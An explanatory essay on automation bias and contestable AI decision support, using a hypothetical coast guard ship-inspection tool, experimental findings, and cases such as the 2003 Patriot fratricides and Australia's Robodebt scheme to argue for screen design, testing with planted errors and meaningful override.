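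The paper reports that cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public, and that they rejected right advice in 44.4 percent, compared with 45.1 percent. These are shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. In the trials where it was wrong, the paper's adjusted estimates are that cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent, so the cadets' rate was still about half the public's.

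The figures for rejecting right advice are probably too high. The researchers defined following advice as switching to it. Each cadet judged five easier aircraft and got AI advice on about four in nine of them, which makes about 524 trials. The paper counts 516, too many for the researchers to have excluded the trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right from the start, got the same answer from the AI and didn't switch would then count as having rejected right advice. Anyone who counts outcomes this way should exclude cases where the operator and the tool agreed from the start.

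The cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 percent) as when they described it as still in testing (4.6 percent). The description made no such difference among the public. Trusting a tested system more is a sensible habit in a future officer, but in the experiment the description had nothing to do with whether the advice was right, so the cadets were responding to a label. If a coast guard prints "extensively tested" on the screen, it will influence its officers, so the system should have been extensively tested in the waters where they work.

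The cadets were better at the task than the public, getting 77 percent right during practice compared with 52 percent. They also took the survey in 2025, while the public took it in 2022. The researchers can't say whether military training made the difference.

Judging first takes time on every ship, including the routine ones, and some people may stick to their first answer out of pride. It also fails if the officer already knows the tool's advice. If the screen lists only ships that score 50 or more, the officer can tell the advice from the list alone, so the coast guard would have to mix in some ships with low scores.

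### The officer's screen

For the ship tool, these results favor the following sequence.

1. The officer sees the transponder record and the ownership record, each with its source and date, but no score.
2. The officer taps "inspect", "leave" or "can't tell".
3. The score appears, with the advice and the two lines for levels 2 and 3.
4. A warning appears only if something about the ship is unusual, such as being in dry dock, or if a record is past its age limit.
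5. The formula, the bars and the list of similar ships stay hidden until the officer asks for them.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recommend hiding the model's workings and warning about unusual cases, but note that both still need testing. The whole sequence needs testing too, because no experiment has tried these parts together. An unusual ship will get no warning if nobody thought to write one for it, so officers shouldn't learn to treat a missing warning as an all-clear.

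### Test the screen before launch

To find out whether the two lines of explanation are worth having, the coast guard should compare the sequence above with a version that leaves out level 2 and the sentence about the flag but keeps the track record. A bare score would be too easy a comparison, since participants in Bansal and colleagues' study got all their benefit from the answer and the confidence figure.

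The test needs officers who will use the tool. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance through people's behavior, and 20 of them used novices. The interventions meant to improve reliance helped in seven studies, hurt in five and had no clear effect in six, so a designer can't assume that a sensible idea will work.

**Planted errors.** Each officer judges 50 ships with each display, and the tool is wrong about 10 of each 50. The errors should resemble the ones the coast guard expects, such as a flag that belongs to a previous owner or a receiver that was down for the night. Some should involve smugglers who left their transponders on, so that the tool gives no advice and the officer has to notice the ship unprompted. Kahn and colleagues couldn't test this kind of error because their participants never had a chance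 to act without advice. The errors should be scattered through the session, since officers may trust the tool less after catching one.

The test should run at a realistic pace. For most of it, each officer has five minutes per ship, with radio calls coming in. For the rest, officers work at the pace of the busiest night of the past year. At five minutes each, 100 ships take more than eight hours, so the test needs at least two sessions. Each ship should appear with the explanation for half of the officers and without it for the other half, in case some ships are harder than others.

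The coast guard needs about 350 judgments of wrong advice with each display to have a four in five chance of detecting that officers override 30 percent of it with one display and 40 percent with the other. Forty officers who each see ten errors per display would provide 400. These numbers are a rough guide because one officer's answers resemble each other, but having each officer use both displays removes much of the difference between people. A test with ten officers, the median number of clinicians in the studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, would miss most changes of this size.

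Before the test, the coast guard decides what result would justify using the explanation. The gap between how often officers accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice should widen, and they should not accept more wrong advice than before. The explanation in the table of 100 ships would fail both conditions, even though it raised the score by six points.

The test should also record how long each decision took and which records the officer opened. If officers with the explanation catch no more errors than officers without it, this data may show whether they never looked at the flag or looked and drew the wrong conclusion. The report can include satisfaction ratings, but they shouldn't affect the pass mark.

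If the real tool is wrong for one ship in fifty, a test with errors for one in five will make officers more alert than they will be at work, so it will overstate how many errors they catch. This is hard to avoid, but the coast guard can add a long session in which the only error comes near the end. Forty officers would give forty judgments of that error, so if half of them catch it, the true share could be anywhere from about 35 to 65 percent. That estimate is imprecise, but it is enough to reveal a very large drop in the share of officers who catch errors.

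Before the test, officers should practice on ships with known answers and see the correct answer after each one. They can't rely on learning this at work, because they find out what was on a ship only if somebody boards it, so an officer who wrongly lets a smuggler pass will usually never know.

### Keep measuring after launch

The emergency physicians who ignored an accurate tool show that people can behave differently at work than in a test. For the first few months, the software could show the explanation for a random half of the ships and record both the officer's first answer and the final decision. If officers decide the same way with and without the explanation, it serves no purpose. If they agree with the tool more often when they see the explanation, the coast guard will need to board some ships at random to find out whether officers are agreeing with the tool's errors.

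It can also keep planting errors by occasionally adding an invented ship to the queue. Officers should know that this happens, but not when. Repeating the test matters most after a model update, because an officer who has learned where the old version goes wrong may trust the new one in the wrong places. Each invented ship needs a hidden mark in the software so the system can stop any order to send a boat before it leaves the harbor.

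## Let the operator challenge the output

Suppose the officer with the ship that scores 80 phones the registry about the three-year-old flag and learns that it is false. A clerk had confused the owner with a smuggling firm of nearly the same name. To act on this, the officer needs five separate powers:

1. **Question the output.** The officer can open the score and see the two records behind it, with their sources and dates. Without this there would have been no reason to phone the registry.
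2. **Enter contrary evidence and see the result recomputed.** The officer marks the flag as false and types in who at the registry said so and when. The tool returns 30 and withdraws its advice.
3. **Override the advice.** Some objections don't fit any input. If the ship is in dry dock, both records may be right and the score stays at 80, so the officer has to be able to decide against boarding and give the reason.
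4. **Have the error recorded and corrected at its source.** The officer's entry changes one case. If the owner has five other ships, each of them carries the same false flag until somebody at the registry deletes it.
5. **Obtain outside review.** The registry may refuse to delete the flag, or a supervisor may order the boarding anyway. Somebody who neither runs the tool nor answers for the number of boardings then has to decide. The owner needs a similar route, which the legal rights to contest a decision only partly provide.

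An override button alone gives the officer only the third power. The officer could use it to spare this ship a boarding, but the other five would stay flagged.

The research term for systems built this way is "contestable". *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) draws on existing literature to propose a framework for them. Its five features, as listed on Alfrink's summary poster, are built-in safeguards, interactive controls, explanations, intervention requests and tools for scrutiny. The framework also covers how organizations work, including whether corrections and appeals reach the system's developers. It is a useful checklist, but *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023), a later design study, notes that nobody had validated it and that it lacked examples practitioners could apply.

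### Which objections should change the decision

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!*, distinguish two things a person might want after an unfavorable decision. Someone who accepts the decision wants to know what to change to get a better one, while someone who thinks it is wrong wants evidence that will overturn it. They identify three kinds of evidence that should be enough to overturn a decision by the decision maker's own standards.

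One ground for a challenge is a wrong input value, such as the false flag, if correcting it would reverse the decision. Another is a relevant fact that the model has no input for, such as the dry dock. The third is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose the coast guard trains 100 models on the same data by the same procedure, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, and 70 of them advise boarding a ship while 30 don't. If the ship's records warrant boarding, 30 of the models are wrong, and otherwise 70 are. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 30 percent chance of being wrong about this ship.

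Freiesleben and colleagues also prove that counterfactuals and LIME can't do this job, even combined with sound human intuitions. A counterfactual might show that a nearly identical ship would get the opposite advice. If the two ships ought to be treated alike, the tool is wrong about one of them, but not necessarily the one in question. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore recommend telling people which data about them the system used and letting them run the model on alternative values. For the officer, this is the second power.

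*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that the person affected has a harder task when a human makes the final decision, because they also need to know how the human used the recommendation. An owner whose boat was boarded could show that the system was wrong to flag it, and the coast guard could answer that the officer had other reasons.

### Evidence without a verdict

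An operator who sees a recommendation first has to argue against it to challenge it. Miller (2023) thinks this is a design mistake and proposes, in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, that systems should give the evidence for and against each option and usually withhold a verdict. In his example, a program for skin lesions narrows seven possible diagnoses to three. The doctor picks one and sees which signs support it and which count against it, and can then do the same for the others.

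For a silent ship, such a screen might look like this:

| Possible reason for the silence | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| smuggling | the owner is flagged | nobody has confirmed the flag for three years |
| broken transponder | the ship reported a fault last spring | the port logged a repair in June |
| fault in the coast guard's receiver | the receiver restarted that night | it picked up two other ships nearby |

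An officer who learns that the flag is false can see that nothing is left in the "for" column beside smuggling.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea on 302 members of the public, who judged whether 12 houses were low, medium or high in price. The model was wrong about half of them. One group saw the model's answer with the evidence for it. Another saw the evidence for and against all three prices but no answer. When the model was wrong, the second group chose the same answer as the model 53.3 percent of the time, compared with 73.9 percent for the first group. When the model was right, the second group chose a different answer 24.4 percent of the time, compared with 17.8 percent for the first. The two groups took about the same time.

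Those figures depend on the model being wrong half the time. Withholding its answer avoided about 21 wrong decisions in every 100 cases where the model was wrong, and lost about 7 correct ones in every 100 where it was right. If both effects stayed the same for a better model, they would cancel out at about 76 percent accuracy, and above that the ordinary recommendation would lead to more correct decisions. The evidence can also mislead on its own. For one expensive house it pointed strongly to a medium price, and every participant who had to explain their choice on that screen chose medium.

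Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, examined how a recommendation affects the amount of evidence people require. Their 290 participants judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, either alone or with one of four kinds of AI assistance. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. But people who got a recommendation said the theme was present on weaker evidence than people working alone, while those who explored the evidence without a recommendation did not. Participants who knew more about the task were just as affected.

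A coast guard should care about this even if accuracy stays the same. Suppose 100 ships carry contraband and 100 don't. One officer boards 60 of the first and 10 of the second, and another boards 75 and 25. Both are right about 150 ships out of 200. The usual measure of how much evidence someone requires is

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where H is the share of guilty ships boarded, F is the share of innocent ships boarded, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. The first officer has a c of 0.51 and the second a c of 0. The second officer boards 15 more innocent ships, and a report that gave only accuracy would not show it.

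In this experiment, exploring the evidence took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds when people saw only a recommendation. Miller expects his approach to take more mental effort, and recommends it for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where people have time. He also admits that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too.

### Arguments an officer can edit

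Some researchers build a system's reasoning out of separate arguments, so that a person can dispute one without rejecting the rest. In *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026) have a language model read policy documents and draw up arguments for and against each option. Each argument has a strength between 0 and 1, and a fixed formula combines these strengths.

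In an example with invented strengths, the claim "inspect the ship" starts at 0.5. The ship's silent transponder (0.5) and its flag (0.6) support the claim. The argument that most silent transponders are broken (0.6) attacks it. The formula combines the supporting arguments as 1 − (1 − 0.5)(1 − 0.6) = 0.8. Support exceeds attack by 0.2, so the claim moves a fifth of the way from 0.5 to 1, reaching 0.6. The officer then adds "the registry says the flag is false" as an attack on the flag, with strength 0.9. The flag drops to 0.6 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.06, and the combined support drops to 0.53. The attack is stronger by 0.07, so the claim ends at 0.5 × (1 − 0.07), or about 0.47, and the system no longer favors inspection. The officer can check every step, and the explanation is faithful because the system calculates its result from these same arguments.

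The officer's addition affects one ship. Dejl and colleagues focus on corrections to the shared arguments, which change future cases as well. They tested this on 360 invented descriptions of patients with glioblastoma, a brain tumor, and nine treatments. They chose one patient for whom the system had ranked treatments badly, adjusted the strengths of some arguments about one radiotherapy dose, and clarified two definitions about surgery. Across all the patients, the share of recommendations matching an oncologist's rules rose from 80 to 88 percent. The gain was this large partly because the descriptions varied only a few traits, so one mistake recurred many times. They had also deliberately picked a middling version of the system, and no clinicians have used it yet.

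A shared correction also spreads the officer's own mistakes. If an officer lowers the strength of the silence argument after one bad night with a receiver, the change helps smugglers everywhere. The coast guard should let officers propose such changes and have someone else test each one on a few hundred stored cases before it takes effect.

Another approach is to let the person argue with the system in words. In *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (2024), 153 people predicted whether applicants would get into graduate school. Some worked alone, some made a prediction and then saw a model's prediction with an explanation, and some discussed each point of disagreement with a chatbot built on the model. The discussion group was right 59.8 percent of the time, compared with 52.4 percent for the explanation group. When the model was wrong, the discussion group also ended up wrong in 47 percent of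 cases, compared with 65 percent for the explanation group. But the discussion group was not significantly more accurate than people working alone, and it took a median of 236 seconds per decision, compared with 33 for the explanation group and 23 for people working alone. Each person judged only four applicants, and the model was right about two of them.

The discussion did help 15 of the 48 people who talked to the model notice that it favored American applicants over Asian ones, a bias the explanations could have hidden.

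The chatbot changed its position by taking a weighted average of its own opinion and the user's, giving more weight to a strong argument and less to its own view when it was uncertain. That is reasonable for opinions, such as how much a recommendation letter should count, but not for facts. If a flag is false, and the model gives it 30 points while the officer gives it 0, an equally weighted average still leaves it at 15. Thirteen participants also couldn't tell why or how the system had updated its views. When a record is corrected, the system should replace the old value and show the new score beside the old one.

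A simpler control lets the operator exclude a source and run the recommendation again. *Visible Reasoning* (2026) describes a prototype that offers this for a language model's advice on careers, investments and travel. An early evaluation asked 50 people to give a thumbs up or down on whether the ranked evidence helped them understand and trust the recommendation. These ratings don't show whether anyone caught a wrong recommendation.

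### One hundred recommendations in a shift

Checking recommendations takes time. An officer who gets 100 recommendations in an eight-hour shift has 4.8 minutes for each, and a phone call to the registry takes four. If a full check takes 12 minutes, because the officer also has to compare the transponder log with the receiver's, the officer can check 40 ships and has no time left for the other 60. If every ship that isn't fully checked gets even one minute, the number of full checks falls to about 34. Redesigning the screen won't make up the missing time, so the coast guard has to choose among three responses.

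The coast guard could send fewer recommendations by restricting the list to ships that a boat can reach, but then somebody has decided in advance not to look at the others. Raising the cut-off won't work, since every ship that the tool recommends scores 80.

It can add staff. Checking 100 ships takes 20 hours, so it needs three officers on the shift, allowing for breaks.

Another option is to choose which 40 recommendations to check. Suppose 10 of the 100 are wrong. Forty ships picked at random would include about four of the errors. If eight of the ten errors are among the 30 ships with the oldest records, the officer would find eight or nine by checking those 30 and ten others at random. The random checks are needed to detect errors that start to appear elsewhere. Over 20 shifts they cover 200 ships, enough to show whether the error rate among the supposedly safe recommendations is nearer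 3 percent or 10.

The coast guard also has to decide what happens to the 60 unchecked ships. If it boards them anyway, it should log them as "unchecked". Asking an officer to tap "approve" 60 times would record human decisions that nobody made and leave the officer answerable for them.

### The Patriot batteries in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defense batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy fighter, killing three crew members. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports a third incident, in which a battery mistakenly tracked another American fighter, so the fighter bombed its radar.

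The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait late on March 22 when the Patriot system classified it as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew could have objected, but they saw the classification as an icon on a screen. MIT Technology Review describes the station as displaying the computers' conclusions this way. The aircraft's automatic friend-or-foe signal had failed. According to the British accident summary, the crew had about a minute to decide, and if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the plane as its flight path changed. They could override the system by holding fire, but they would be risking their lives if the classification was correct.

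The British report, quoted in The Register (2004), described the crew as inexperienced, heavily reliant on technology and without equipment that could have helped them identify the plane. Training also made an objection less likely. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly for ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had withered.

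The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that the systems had too much autonomy and that troops should have had a greater role in choosing targets, according to SpaceNews. It also found that the military couldn't combine the Patriot's data with data from other sensors. Without that data, a greater role would not have helped much, because a crew with only the icon has nothing to check it against. People had seen the identification problem before the war, but nobody with the power to correct it at its source had done so. The board called the problem "not exactly a surprise" and, in a passage quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, was puzzled that the deficiency "never garners enough resolve and support to result in a robust fix".

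### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's welfare agency used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to claim back benefits. It compared the income people had reported every two weeks with tax office records of their annual income. If the figures didn't match and the person didn't supply payslips, the system spread the annual income evenly over the year.

Someone who earned $26,000 in six months of work and then spent six months on benefits with no income averaged $1,000 every two weeks over the year. The system therefore treated them as having hidden $1,000 every two weeks while on benefits and demanded money back, even though they had reported everything correctly.

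Claimants could object, but only with payslips that were sometimes years old, from employers who might no longer exist. Caseworkers had objected to the scheme too. Before it began, they would often have asked the employer for the records, which the agency had the legal power to demand. The new process saved money by removing most of that checking. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of the department about the errors in 2017, but the scheme continued.

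Lawyers in another department had advised in 2014 that averaging income this way was inconsistent with the law. From 2017, members of an independent tribunal reached the same view and canceled individual debts. These decisions were not public, and the agency did not appeal them but kept using the same calculation for everyone else. The government conceded the point only in a Federal Court case in November 2019. By then the scheme had claimed about 1.7 billion Australian dollars from more than 400,000 people. A royal commission condemned it in 2023.

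The tribunal was an outside review that worked for the people who reached it, but nothing connected its decisions to the rule that had produced their debts. In Dejl and colleagues' terms, each correction was local. A coast guard can guard against this by grouping successful challenges by cause. If three in a month have the same cause, such as confused company names, somebody has to search for every other ship it affects, and the tool should withhold its advice on those ships in the meantime.

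### What an override costs

Officers may accept advice they doubt because they can blame the tool if it is wrong, whereas an officer who overrides correct advice and lets a smuggler go takes the blame alone. The screen can make this worse if accepting takes one tap and overriding takes a six-minute form. An officer who overrides the advice on ten ships in a shift then spends an hour on forms, which is the time for about 12 other ships. Both choices should take the same effort, for instance one tap and one short reason. Supervisors should judge an override by what the officer could have known at the time, and treat reasonable overrides and reasonable acceptances alike when they turn out wrong.

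The log of a challenge should record what the officer saw and entered, the score before and after, the decision, the reason, the time it took and what happened to the correction. The number of days between an officer's report and the registry's fix is probably the most useful figure, since the remark about the school in Minab sat in another system for almost seven years.

Managers are more likely to look at the override rate, which is easy to misread. Here are three officers who each receive 100 recommendations, ten of them wrong:

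| Officer | Overrides | Wrong advice overridden | Right advice overridden | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 10 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

A and B have the same rate, although A catches nearly every error and B almost none. A sales brochure could present C's rate of 1 percent as proof that officers agree with the tool 99 percent of the time, and a nearly perfect tool would produce the same rate. To tell the cases apart, the coast guard needs to know which advice was wrong. Finding out takes random boardings, full checks of a sample of accepted advice, and planted errors. The time stamps also help. If a check takes 12 minutes and the median approval takes 20 seconds, the agreement rate doesn't measure how good the tool is.

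Reviews after the fact should therefore cover overrides, accepted advice, and ships that the tool never recommended. If developers train the next model on the overrides, as they will want to, B's overrides will teach it to make errors.

### Approval at speed

Armed forces face the same problem with less time and worse consequences. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, warn that over-reliance can turn the human into a "passive approver" of recommendations. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, made a similar point to a human rights commission of the US Congress in September 2026. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she said in testimony reported by Military Times, arguing that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge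 the recommendation. Other witnesses asked the Pentagon to review strikes afterwards for errors in AI-assisted targeting, and to state in its annual reports on civilian casualties whether AI was involved. Current law doesn't require the reports to include this.

An article in War on the Rocks accepts that existing oversight can't keep up and argues for redesigning it. It calculates that the widely cited figure of 1,000 strikes in 24 hours in the war with Iran leaves about 86 seconds for each targeting decision. But 86 seconds is the interval between strikes, and if 50 teams work at once, each has 72 minutes per strike. The 86-second limit applies only at a point that every strike has to pass through, such as one commander's approval, so it is a better argument against having a single approver than against checking. As on the coast guard's shift, what matters is how many minutes of qualified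 people's time the organization provides for each decision.

The article itself proposes using AI for the oversight, above all as a "live red team" that keeps testing each recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. It also calls on allied governments to agree now on which judgments stay with people, such as whether a lawful strike would wreck ceasefire talks. It concedes that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saves, and that the system may already have decided which options a commander sees. Nobody can challenge the exclusion of an option if they never learn that it was a candidate.

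A red team of this kind could be fast enough, and it would not get tired on the hundredth case. But a second program that read the same ownership database would only repeat the mistaken flag. To be useful, it would need a source that the first program doesn't use, such as the registry's sale documents or this week's satellite image, and it would have to report its findings to a person with time to act on them.
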